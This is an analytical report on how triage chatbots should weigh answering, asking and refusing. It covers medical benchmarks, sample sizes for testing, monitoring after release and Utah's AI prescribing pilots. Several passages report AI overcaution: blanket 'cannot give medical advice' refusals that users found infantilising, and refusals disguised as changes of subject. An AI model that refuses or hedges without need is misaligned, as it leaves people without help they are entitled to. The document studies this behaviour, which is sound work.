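The physicians disagreed about whether the other asthma patient, the one without test results, needed the emergency department. This may be partly because they differed on how to weigh a missed emergency against an unnecessary visit. Yamin and colleagues point out that two clinicians can agree on the probability of an emergency and still give different advice because they weigh these errors differently. If that happened here, more medical evidence about the patient would not settle which answer was right.

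A direct comparison would give one model the same cases in both formats, with and without a stated cost ratio. If the ratio removed the misses in both formats, the threshold would be the better explanation. If the formats still gave different results at the same ratio, the format itself would matter. Until someone runs this comparison, a developer who chooses a threshold using yes-or-no answers shouldn't assume that it will still apply when the chatbot replies in prose.

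## Choosing between answering, asking and refusing

A chatbot that can't tell whether someone has an emergency can ask a question before recommending home care or hospital. If missing an emergency is 20 times as bad as sending someone to hospital unnecessarily, asking a quick and fairly reliable question is the best choice when the chance of an emergency is between about 1.4% and 26.8%. Refusing to answer is best only if the person, or whoever they turn to next, would decide better than the chatbot.

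### When a question is worth asking

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer replaced their single threshold with two, to add the option of testing before deciding on treatment. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test and act on the result if it is in between. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* points out that threshold reasoning also applies to decisions about sending a patient to a higher level of care.

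For a chatbot, the test is a question. In an invented example, a needless referral costs 1, a missed emergency costs 20, and a question costs 0.05 for the user's time. Of the people with an emergency, 90% give an answer that points to one (the sensitivity). Of the others, 80% give a reassuring answer (the specificity). If p is the probability of an emergency, the expected losses are:

- Home care: 20p
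- Emergency department: 1 − p
- Ask, then follow the answer: 0.05 + (0.1 × 20p) + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.25 + 1.8p

The last line adds up the losses from asking the question, from emergencies that the answer fails to reveal, and from false alarms. Asking has the same loss as home care when p is 1.4%, and the same loss as the emergency department when p is 26.8%.

| Chance of an emergency | Home care | Emergency department | Ask first |
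|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| 10% | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 40% | 8.00 | 0.60 | 0.97 |

Asking helps most near the old threshold of 4.8%, where home care and hospital are about equally bad.

A question is useful only if the answer could change the advice. An alarming answer raises a probability of 1% to about 4.3%, which is too low for a referral, and a reassuring answer lowers a probability of 30% to about 5.1%, which is too high for home care. The range of probabilities where asking is best shrinks if the question is less informative. With a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 60%, it runs only from 3.1% to 8.3%. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* gives the general equations for tests of any accuracy.

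Some people leave without answering the chatbot's question. On Symptomate, 46% of those who started the chatbot quit before getting a recommendation. If a tenth of users leave when asked a question and stay at home, the upper limit in the example falls from 26.8% to 16.7%, while the lower limit hardly changes. The chatbot should therefore give someone at fairly high risk provisional advice along with the question, so that if they leave without answering, they have at least seen that they may need to go to hospital.

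### What a refusal costs

After a refusal, the person decides, so the expected loss of refusing is that of their decision. It equals 20p times the share of emergencies they would miss, plus (1 − p) times the share of other cases in which they would go to hospital needlessly. Laypeople judging written cases missed 32.5% of emergencies and chose emergency care for about 10% of the other cases. At those rates, the expected loss is 0.1 + 6.4p.

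Suppose the man with asthma is at home in the evening with nobody to ring, and the chatbot estimates a 10% chance that he is having an emergency. Refusing would be a mistake, because asking whether he can finish a sentence has an expected loss of 0.43, compared with 0.74 for refusing, 0.90 for sending him to hospital and 2.00 for telling him to stay at home.

Refusing can be right when the user can reach someone better placed to assess the problem. Suppose a woman who came home from an operation yesterday asks about redness around the wound, and her ward has given her a 24-hour number answered by a nurse. Her chance of a dangerous infection is also 10%. The nurse has her notes, and would catch 95% of such infections but needlessly bring in 10% of patients without one. If the chatbot declines to assess the wound and the woman rings the ward, the expected loss is 0.19, less than half the loss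 from asking.

That holds only if she rings. If more than about 13% of people in her position would stay at home after a refusal, asking becomes the better choice. The chatbot should therefore tell her to ring the ward now, which is hardly a refusal.

The formula probably makes refusal look better than it is for people at very low risk. At a 1% risk, it gives a loss of 0.16 for refusal and 0.20 for home care. But it assumes that everyone told to stay at home obeys, while people who are refused advice use their own judgement. In practice, someone who feels very ill may go to hospital even if told to stay at home. The laypeople's average accuracy is probably also too high for these cases, because an emergency that the chatbot rates as a 1% risk is likely to be hard for the patient to recognise too.

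### How often chatbots refuse or add a disclaimer

The few outright refusals in *HealMed* were all in languages other than English. GPT-4o refused most often, in 0.44% of its 3,600 answers, and the published percentages imply that 14 of its 16 refusals were in Swahili or Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused in 0.06% of its answers, o4-mini in 0.03%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. A developer who checks for refusals only in English could miss those in other languages.

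Disclaimers have also become rare. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 common patient questions, asking each question three times. They counted a disclaimer only if the model stated that it was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice, so a suggestion to consult a doctor did not count.

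The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 12.4% in 2023, 7.5% in 2024 and 0.97% in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and most of the 2024 average comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which added a disclaimer to 57.2% of its answers. But in 2025, none of the four models tested exceeded 2.1%.

Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers in every medical answer, because people may mistake a fluent reply for professional advice. A disclaimer could make someone doubt a wrong answer, but putting one on every answer gives them equal reason to doubt the right ones. It also doesn't help the man with asthma decide where to go. The researchers' suggestion that disclaimers should vary with the seriousness of the question is more promising, though such disclaimers are already close to triage advice.

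### OpenAI's stated policy

In late 2025, a rumour spread that ChatGPT would no longer give medical advice. OpenAI denied this and said the model's behaviour had not changed, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same despite online rumors*. The company had updated its usage policy on 29 October. According to Analytics Insight, the policy prohibits using OpenAI's products for "tailored advice that requires a license" without a suitable professional's involvement. This restriction already existed before the update.

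That policy governs what people do with the products. The Model Spec sets out how the models should reply, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it the company's formal framework for model behaviour. One of its rules is to provide information without giving regulated advice. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists this as a developer-level rule, so a company building a medical product on the model can change it but an ordinary user can't.

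The Model Spec illustrates the rule with a user who feels dizzy. According to a summary on the personal site phosseini, the model should describe possible causes, such as dehydration or low blood pressure, and encourage the user to see a professional, but not attempt a diagnosis. A chatbot that did only that would give a blanket referral without indicating how soon to go. OpenAI's models often go further. For example, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 of its prose answers about one asthma patient.

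### What HealthBench rewards

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, gives some idea of which replies the company wants. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, where they use it to evaluate their own company's medical assistant, DR. INFO. The test has 5,000 conversations, each with physician-written criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. The score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available, with negative scores raised to zero.

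Three of its seven themes relate directly to the choice between answering and asking. The emergency referral theme covers both failing to send someone to urgent care and sending them needlessly. The context-seeking theme tests whether a model notices that important facts are missing and asks for them. The hedging theme tests whether it expresses uncertainty when the case or the evidence warrants it.

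In one case, a haemophilia patient's blood pressure is falling after a joint bleed. A reply earns 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first sentence or two, and loses 10 if it never does. DR. INFO earned 7 points for mentioning fluids but left out the call for help, so its total was −3 out of a possible 25 and its final score was zero. The same reply would have scored 17 out of 25 if it had begun with the call for help.

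Another user demanded a definite cause for a headache and refused to give more information. DR. INFO replied that it could not diagnose the headache from so little and recommended consulting a professional. It got full marks for hedging and for recommending professional advice. The criteria that Ravichandran and colleagues print for this case do not include how soon the person should go, so a blanket referral can score well.

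HealthBench's points can't be used to measure how much worse one kind of error is than another. According to *GAPS* (2025), a paper about a rival benchmark, people chose the weights without a clear reason for ranking one element above another. The mix of cases also differs from ordinary use. Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) took cases from the emergency referral theme for *AcuityBench*. Of the 250 that had a single clear level of urgency, 188 were emergencies, so a model that strongly favoured sending people to the emergency department would be right about most of them. A newer version, HealthBench Professional, is even less like the public's questions, because its 525 tasks come from clinicians' own chats, according to *MDIA* (2026).

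Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians disagreed about whether a reply met a criterion in 22.5% of 29,511 graded cases. Disagreement was highest for context-seeking (30.0%), above average for emergency referrals (25.8%) and below average for hedging (19.2%). So physicians agreed least about when a model should ask for more information, which the three-action model is meant to settle.

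Missing information also made disagreement more likely. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the only uncertainty was medical. Most cases had two graders, and missing information explained only about 3% of the variation. Still, if physicians disagree because a fact is missing, asking for that fact may help more than rewording the advice.

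### How refusals feel to users and clinicians

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied AI refusals in conversations about mental health. They surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States, then interviewed 16 of them. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), professionals rated example refusals at 4.07 on average and users rated them at 3.64. Both averages are near the midpoint, but individual ratings varied widely. The examples came from news stories and Reddit, where people mostly report bad experiences, so typical refusals may be less harmful than these.

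One user who was interviewed had told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He already knew he could see a doctor, and found the reply infantilising. Another user was angry when ChatGPT told him to get help, but later thought it had been right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, which made the advice easy to follow.

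Some refusals were hard to recognise because a chatbot might change the subject while appearing to continue the conversation. One user came to prefer being told plainly that it couldn't help, since she could at least tell what was happening. In triage, an unrecognised refusal could be dangerous, because a person who reads a page of general information may think the chatbot has assessed the symptoms and found nothing urgent.

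Both groups wanted the chatbot to ask a clarifying question before it refused. One professional said clinicians assess suicidal thoughts by asking about a plan, intent, means and access, and raise their level of concern as the answers come in. This is the asking option in the three-action model, with several questions instead of one. The professionals generally supported referral to human care even when it was imperfect, because they considered a model's replies too unpredictable in a crisis.

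### Conditional advice and the order of a reply

Doctors often tell a patient which changes should bring them back, which is called safety-netting. A chatbot does the same when it advises home care but adds that the person should go to hospital if the pain spreads. This kind of conditional advice can cover changes that haven't happened yet, which asking a question can't. Chatbots already use it in more than half of their prose answers about triage.

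A model that gives conditional advice risks never deciding how urgent the case is. Linzmayer and colleagues gave 12 models the same 527 clear cases in two formats. In one, the model chose one of four urgency levels. In the other, it replied freely, and GPT-4.1 judged which level the reply conveyed.

| Model | Undertriage, choosing a level | Undertriage, free reply | Overtriage, choosing a level | Overtriage, free reply |
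|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | 25.6% | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 16.5% | 18.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 17.8% | 14.2% | 4.9% |
| Average of all 12 | 11.5% | 23.8% | 17.9% | 4.7% |

Every model undertriaged more and overtriaged less when it replied freely. In emergencies, a common fault was opening with mild advice, such as contacting a doctor, and listing the reasons for going to hospital only later. Part of the shift may come from the judge, which had to reduce a conditional reply to one triage level. But its verdicts matched human raters' about 75% to 84% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 73% of the time.

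If a user has reported a danger sign, the chatbot should act on it rather than repeat it back as a condition for the user to check. It should use conditions only for facts the user hasn't mentioned and for changes that may come later. If one of those facts would mean an emergency, it should come first, as in "go to the emergency department now if you can't finish a sentence; otherwise see a doctor tomorrow". The haemophilia case in HealthBench rewards the same order.

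Safety-netting also fails if people don't check. Suppose the chatbot turns its question into a condition, and the sign is as informative as in the earlier example. At a 10% risk, the expected loss is 0.38 if everyone checks and acts on what they find. If only seven in ten do, it rises to 0.87, almost as bad as sending everybody to hospital. One user interviewed by Tang and colleagues doubted that people follow such instructions. He guessed that almost nobody rushes to an emergency room because the label on a headache pill tells them to see a doctor if the pain lasts three days.

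That is one man's guess, and direct measurements of how often people act on a chatbot's conditional advice are hard to find. Until someone measures this, if the user can check a fact during the conversation, asking about it is safer than giving advice that depends on it.

### A cautious first step and a stricter second one

A service can also combine a sensitive first step with a specific second one, as NHS 111 does with its call handlers and clinicians. In the previous section's example, system A caught 95% of emergencies but flagged 30% of everyone else. Suppose it passes everyone it flags to a second step with the same accuracy as the question above. If 2% of 100,000 users have emergencies and the two steps make errors independently, the results are:

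| Policy | Emergencies missed | Needless referrals | Net benefit (cost ratio 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A alone | 100 | 29,400 | 430 |
| System B alone | 300 | 9,800 | 1,210 |
| System A, then the second step | 290 | 5,880 | 1,416 |

The combination performs better than either system alone before accounting for the burden of the second step. But it misses almost three times as many emergencies as system A alone, because the second step can only remove people from the urgent group. People whom the first step wrongly classifies as non-urgent never reach the second.

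It is also optimistic to assume that the two steps make independent errors. If one model does both, it may misjudge the same person twice for the same reason. A nurse would be a better second step, but this costs money and the patient has to wait. A developer without nurses could have the chatbot ask further questions about each danger sign, as long as it keeps the urgent advice in place until the answers clearly rule out an emergency.

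### Following a nurse's protocol

Developers can also make a chatbot follow the written protocols that telephone nurses use. The protocol then sets the level of caution, and the language model mainly has to interpret what people write.

*Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes TriageMD, a chatbot that uses 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. One part of the system picks a flowchart from the user's age, sex and opening words. A second part decides whether each reply means yes or no, and a third writes the messages. If a reply is unclear, the chatbot stays on the same question.

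TriageMD picked the right flowchart on the first try for 84.7% of 2,000 opening statements. It then handled 99.1% of 37,200 replies acceptably, which included staying at the same step when a reply was vague. If its errors were independent, it would pick the right flowchart and handle every reply acceptably in about 81% of conversations with five questions. Most of the risk is therefore in choosing the flowchart. Someone with both chest pain and shortness of breath, for example, could fit more than one.

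Language models wrote all the opening statements and replies. The test measured whether the chatbot followed the flowcharts, not whether its final advice suited a real patient.

Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, tested a system that follows 314 commercial guidelines for telephone nurses. It reads a nurse's note of the call, picks a guideline and answers every question in it with yes or no. The most urgent question answered yes determines the advice. On 566 scenarios, the system chose the right disposition 95% of the time, compared with 47% for the same model without the guidelines. Overtriage fell from 44% to 2%, and undertriage fell from 10% to 4%.

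The publisher of the guidelines wrote each of those scenarios to test a single question in a single guideline. The researchers acknowledge that this is circular. Accuracy was far lower on two sets of vignettes from other sources, at 58% on 37 of the symptom checker cases from 2015 and 41% on 43 cases from an earlier test of GPT-3. The 47% for the model alone also partly measures how well it guessed one publisher's fine distinctions among 14 dispositions. When it had to choose among only five levels of urgency, it got 67% right.

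The guidelines themselves seem to account for most of the gain. When the researchers pasted the selected guideline into the prompt and let the model choose, it got 90% right. A developer could try that first, though the more rigid system leaves a record of which question decided each case.

Clinical experts judged that the outside vignettes lacked the detail the guidelines require, so a nurse would have had to ask for more. ALLMTS can't ask, and it treats any symptom the note doesn't mention as absent. This may be reasonable for a nurse's finished note, but it is unsafe for a patient's first message. The researchers are developing a version that can mark a fact as unknown and either ask about it or pass the case to a nurse.

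### Do models look for the missing warning sign?

Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, argue that language models in general share this fault. They imagine a woman who tells a chatbot only that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot doesn't ask how quickly the pain peaked. It suggests a tension headache or migraine and advises routine follow-up.

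They blame the way developers train models. A model first learns to continue text in the most probable way, then to give replies that people like. They argue that neither stage teaches it to look for a fact that nobody has mentioned or to treat a missed emergency as worse than an unnecessary scan.

Their strongest evidence comes from 1,000 simulated headache consultations. The AI models recognised that they couldn't yet decide in 5.2% of consultations when the patient's account was complete, and in only 13.8% when it was 20% complete. They also didn't consider a wider range of illnesses when they had less information. In the three-action model, a shorter history should usually make asking more attractive, but these AI models hardly responded to it.

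However, the claim about how models weigh errors is too strong, because the models that Yamin and colleagues tested all weighed misses more heavily without being told to. This result shows that ordinary training can produce caution about misses. It doesn't show that the models would have looked for a missing fact, since the test cases supplied all the relevant ones.

There is also evidence that the right instructions can improve a model's questions. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 13,917 people in which some chatbots interviewed users systematically before suggesting a diagnosis. These chatbots did better than those that let the user lead, and their lists of possible illnesses were more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations. However, the study measured diagnosis, and a chatbot can name the right illness but still give the wrong advice about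 how urgently the person needs care.

Telling a model to ask more questions is not enough. In one experiment, prompting a model to gather more history lowered its diagnostic accuracy by as much as 11.3%. Choosing the single most informative question at each step can also fail, because two facts may matter only in combination.

The three-action model suggests starting with questions that cause few false alarms, because false alarms are the main drawback of asking when an emergency is unlikely. If asking whether a headache peaked within seconds had a specificity of 95% instead of 80%, with the other numbers unchanged, it would be worth asking when the risk of an emergency was as low as about 0.6%, instead of 1.4%. A chatbot could therefore reasonably ask that question of many people who turn out to have an ordinary headache.

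## Testing the chosen setting and watching it in use

If a chatbot catches all 59 emergencies in a test, its developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of emergencies like those. Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 emergencies without a miss. These numbers hold only if the emergencies are independent, so 16 variants of the same case provide much less evidence than 16 separate cases. The developer also has to keep checking after release, because both the model and its users change.

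### Levels, labels and cases

Before testing the chatbot, the developer should choose the levels of urgency, the physicians who will label the cases and the error rates that would count as a pass. The scale needs a separate level for same-day care. The ChatGPT Health test used a four-level scale on which same-day advice fell between two levels, so scorers had to pick one.

Several physicians should label each case independently, and the developer should publish how often they disagreed. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a physician review contested answers, the physician always agreed with at least one AI judge about what the chatbot had recommended. Most of the remaining disagreement was about what the chatbot should have recommended, and better scoring software can't resolve that.

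The cases should come from real queries. A random sample contains few emergencies, so the developer also needs a separate set of them. The developer should measure the false-positive rate on the random sample and the sensitivity on the emergency set. *IyawoBench v2.0* uses 200 artificial cases, half of them emergencies, generated from the statistics of 1,200 patient visits to 19 Nigerian health centres. Using artificial cases protects patients' privacy, but these cases include measurements such as blood pressure, which someone typing at home may not have.

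Leaving out measurements can make a case unrealistic too. The ChatGPT Health researchers removed the glucose reading from a case of ketoacidosis in a patient with known diabetes. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that such a patient would normally have a reading available. A case without one would be more realistic if the patient didn't yet know they had diabetes, but the right advice may then differ.

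They also recommend reporting cases with and without test results separately. When their six models answered patients' messages in prose, 76 of the 110 errors on cases with test results were overtriage, while 103 of the 197 errors on cases with symptoms only were undertriage. The combined totals, 137 undertriage and 170 overtriage, don't show this difference.

### Scripted answers to the chatbot's questions

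For each case, the tester writes an opening message and the patient's answer to every question a careful nurse might ask. As in the Dutch test calls, the chatbot gets a fact only if it asks for it, and the tester scores its final advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider this the most important experiment missing from research on chatbot triage, including their own.

With scripted answers, the tester doesn't need a second language model to play the patient. Such a model might add a fact that a real patient would leave out. Someone still has to match each of the chatbot's questions to a scripted answer, and a vague question could match two. The tester should also record the advice in the chatbot's first reply, because some users leave without answering its questions.

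Next, the tester should repeat the cases in different wordings, such as brief, worried and misspelt versions, and in the answer format that users will see. Changing only the answer format, from a single letter to prose, raised emergency undertriage from 21% to 50%. The model's settings may matter as well. When told to reason like a clinician, Claude Opus 4.6 got 86.7% of cases right without extended thinking but 81.7% with it, mainly because it then overtriaged more of the cases that had no test results. This difference comes from a single run and may be chance, but it is a good reason to test the exact model, instructions and settings that users will get.

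### Strict and lenient sensitivity

Suppose a chatbot tells someone with meningitis to see a doctor today instead of going to hospital immediately. It has recognised that something is wrong but may have allowed too much time. *IyawoBench v2.0* scores such answers in two ways. Strict sensitivity is the share of emergencies that the model refers immediately. Lenient sensitivity also counts "refer today", so the model fails only if it recommends treating the patient at the local health centre.

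The table shows the results for three models. The counts in the fourth column are worked out from the published rates.

| Model | Strict sensitivity | Lenient sensitivity | "Refer today" cases: correct, too urgent, not urgent enough | Local treatment cases correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 5, 51, 4 | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 5, 34, 21 | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23% | 100% | 31, 0, 29 | 95.0% |

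All three models score 100% on the lenient measure, which an earlier version of the benchmark used as its safety score. But Llama 3.1 8B told 77 of the 100 emergency patients that they could wait until later in the day. A program that always answered "refer today" would also have a lenient sensitivity of 100%, but its strict sensitivity would be zero.

Strict sensitivity has the opposite fault, since a same-day referral scores no better than sending the patient home. On its asthma and ketoacidosis cases, ChatGPT Health had a strict sensitivity of 48%, but its lenient sensitivity would be 100% if "within 24 to 48 hours" counted as catching the emergency. A delay of several hours could kill someone with meningitis but might only prolong the pain of a kidney stone. The physicians could therefore record the longest safe delay when they label each emergency, and the tester could count only answers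 that exceed it as misses.

The other columns show why both errors need to be reported at every level. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught every emergency, but it also sent 51 of the 60 "refer today" patients to hospital immediately. A reader can't tell from its overall accuracy of 63% which way it erred.

### How many emergencies are enough?

If a chatbot misses a share m of emergencies, its chance of catching n in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. A chatbot with a 5% miss rate has a 4.8% chance of catching all 59 emergencies in a test, or less than one in 20. More generally, when a chatbot misses none of n emergencies, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/n.

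| Emergencies, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Queries needed if 2% are emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 2,950 |
| 100 | 3% | 5,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 14,950 |

If a test of 59 emergencies allowed no misses, a good chatbot with a true miss rate of 2% would fail about 70% of the time. A test of 311 emergencies could allow up to nine misses and still show a miss rate below 5%. The same chatbot would pass that test about 90% of the time.

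At a 2% base rate, finding 311 emergencies would take about 15,550 random queries. Collecting emergencies separately, for instance from people who later went to hospital, saves most of that work, but the result then applies only to emergencies of the kind collected. False alarms are much easier to measure. A random sample of 2,950 queries includes about 2,890 non-emergencies, enough to measure a false-positive rate of 10% to within about one percentage point.

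The calculation changes if a test repeats the same cases. ChatGPT Health gave 128 answers about textbook emergencies and missed none. If those answers were independent, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 2.3%. But they came from 16 variants of each of eight vignettes. If the variants make no difference to the answer, the effective sample is eight, and the bound is about 31%. The eight vignettes cover only four illnesses, and with a sample of four the bound would be about 53%.

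A standard correction gives a figure in between by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (k − 1)r. Here k is the number of variants of each vignette, and r measures how similar the answers to one vignette are, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical). ChatGPT Health's results on the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes give an r of roughly 0.6, though four vignettes are too few for a good estimate. With that value, the 128 answers count as about 13 independent ones, and the bound is about 21%.

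More variants can show whether a friend's remark changes the advice, but only new emergencies will lower the bound much. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their main tests don't account for this problem. One remedy they plan is a case-level bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample of whole cases, each with all its answers, and recalculates the result.

The test needs enough emergencies from each patient group, since triage errors can be more common in some groups than in others. If only six of the 59 emergencies were in Spanish and the chatbot caught them all, its miss rate in Spanish could still be as high as 39%. Comparing groups takes even more cases. The tester needs about 430 emergencies from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a chatbot misses 10% of emergencies in one and 5% in the other.

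Changing only the patient's stated race or sex in otherwise identical messages, as the ChatGPT Health researchers did, can reveal whether the label affects the advice. This costs less than collecting messages written by people in each group, but the test needs those messages too, because changing the label can't reveal errors caused by the way people in a group describe their symptoms.

### After release

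The most direct way to check a chatbot in use is to find out what happened to the people it advised. Researchers could do this for NHS 111 by linking calls to hospital records. With a chatbot, the company usually has the conversations and hospitals have the records. A national health service, or a provider such as Kaiser Permanente that runs its own hospitals, could link the two for a chatbot it offered its patients. An independent company would need its users' consent, and the people who agreed might differ from those who didn't.

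To find undertriage, physicians can instead read a random sample of the conversations in which the chatbot did not recommend emergency care. Out of 100,000 users, System B, the invented chatbot that misses 15% of emergencies, would not send 88,500 to emergency care, and 300 of those would have an emergency. Physicians would have to read about 295 of these conversations, on average, to find one missed emergency, and they might not recognise it if the chatbot never asked for the crucial fact. A message the next day asking whether the person sought care would help, but the sickest users are probably the least likely to reply.

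Incident reports are cheaper still, and can reveal a kind of error that nobody had thought to test for, so each serious report should become a new test case. But they can't give an error rate, because some harm goes unreported. Someone who arrived at hospital a day late may never connect the delay with the chatbot's advice, and someone who died can't report it. According to *IyawoBench v2.0*, the company behind the benchmark handles 60,000 patient visits a day with "a 100% safety record", but the paper doesn't explain how the company looked for harm, so the claim is weak evidence of safety.

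The developer should rerun the whole test whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the amount of reasoning. Fraile Navarro and colleagues expect the error rates they report to go out of date as companies update their models. Running the old and new versions on the same emergencies makes a change in performance easier to detect. If the new version misses six independent emergencies that the old one caught, and catches none that the old one missed, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about 3% of the time. The developer should keep some of the cases private so that a new model can't have learned them in training.

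Between tests, the developer can watch what share of users the chatbot sends to each level of care. A sudden change may mean that the model has changed, though a flu outbreak could also cause one. Steady shares don't prove that the advice is still sound, because the chatbot could start sending the wrong people to each level without changing the shares.

### Utah's staged review of AI prescriptions

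Utah is trying a stricter form of monitoring, in which physicians check every case at first and only some later. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments to adults with mild to moderate acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the company's plan:

| Patients | Physician review |
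|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

Accounts of the schedule differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes approval by one physician for the first 100 patients, then daily reviews, then weekly samples. Before each reduction in oversight, Nolla must meet safety targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

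The first 100 cases could expose a common fault. If physicians agreed with only 90% of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, the AI would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement over 100 patients. The company says clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. An AI with a long-run rate of exactly 96% would reach the 95% threshold about four times in five.

Rare harm is much harder to detect. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be 3%, and with none in 500 it could be 0.6%. A reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has only about a 39% chance of appearing among the first 500. This limit may be acceptable for acne creams, which seldom cause serious harm. The patients also have weekly check-ins, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, so the company can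 learn about side effects that a review of prescriptions would miss.

The same schedule would be a poor test of triage. At a 2% base rate, the first 100 conversations would include about two emergencies and the first 500 about ten. System B would have a 74% chance of missing no emergencies in the first 100 conversations and a 22% chance of missing none in the first 500. The agreement target would be misleading by itself, because a chatbot that told everyone to stay at home would agree with a perfect physician 98% of the time about who needs emergency care. A staged release of a triage chatbot should therefore depend on the number of emergencies reviewed, not the number of patients. Approving each answer in advance would also require physicians on duty at all hours, because someone with chest pain can't wait for a weekly review.

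An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, has larger stages. Physicians are to review the AI's output before approval for the first 250 patients and after approval for the next 1,000, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. No serious events among those 1,000 would put the upper bound on their rate at 0.3%. But the medicines are riskier than acne creams, and include drugs that prevent blood clots, as Aaron and Robertson (2026) note in *The First AI Drug Prescriber*.

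About three months after that pilot began, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had notified the office of a serious safety incident. Physicians were still authorising every renewal, so this was mainly evidence about the AI and the physicians together. The company rated none of the cases where the AI and the clinicians disagreed above "minor-to-moderate" risk. Those disagreements are more informative than the lack of incidents, because they show what the AI would have done alone.

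Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that such designs make human review episodic instead of continuous. The later samples only partly address this objection. If 1% of prescriptions contained some error and a physician reviewed 30 a month, the physician would have about a 26% chance of seeing at least one such error in a month and about an 84% chance in six months. Continuous sampling would eventually find the error, but many patients could receive a wrong prescription first.

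### What US regulators require

Nolla's legal duties come mostly from its contract with the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company responsible for monitoring its AI, provides for auditors vetted by the state, and forbids terms of service that disclaim liability for physical or medical harm. Under the agreement, Utah is relaxing its rules, not endorsing the product. The office's director told KSL that Nolla's monthly reports include the number of patients and any outcomes the company has observed.

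A state can relax only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot does not settle whether Nolla's system is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to review it first. A similar question applies to symptom chatbots, because US law defines a medical device partly by its intended use, and OpenAI's notice for ChatGPT Health says the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

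In the autumn of 2026, the FDA was still working out its approach to generative AI devices. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports a telemedicine trade group's comments on an FDA discussion paper on the subject. The group wants manufacturers to be accountable for their products and supports joint federal and state trials. It also supports predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes in advance how it will change a device and test each change. For a triage chatbot, such a plan could list the emergency test cases to rerun before each new model goes live and set the number of missed emergencies that would stop the release.
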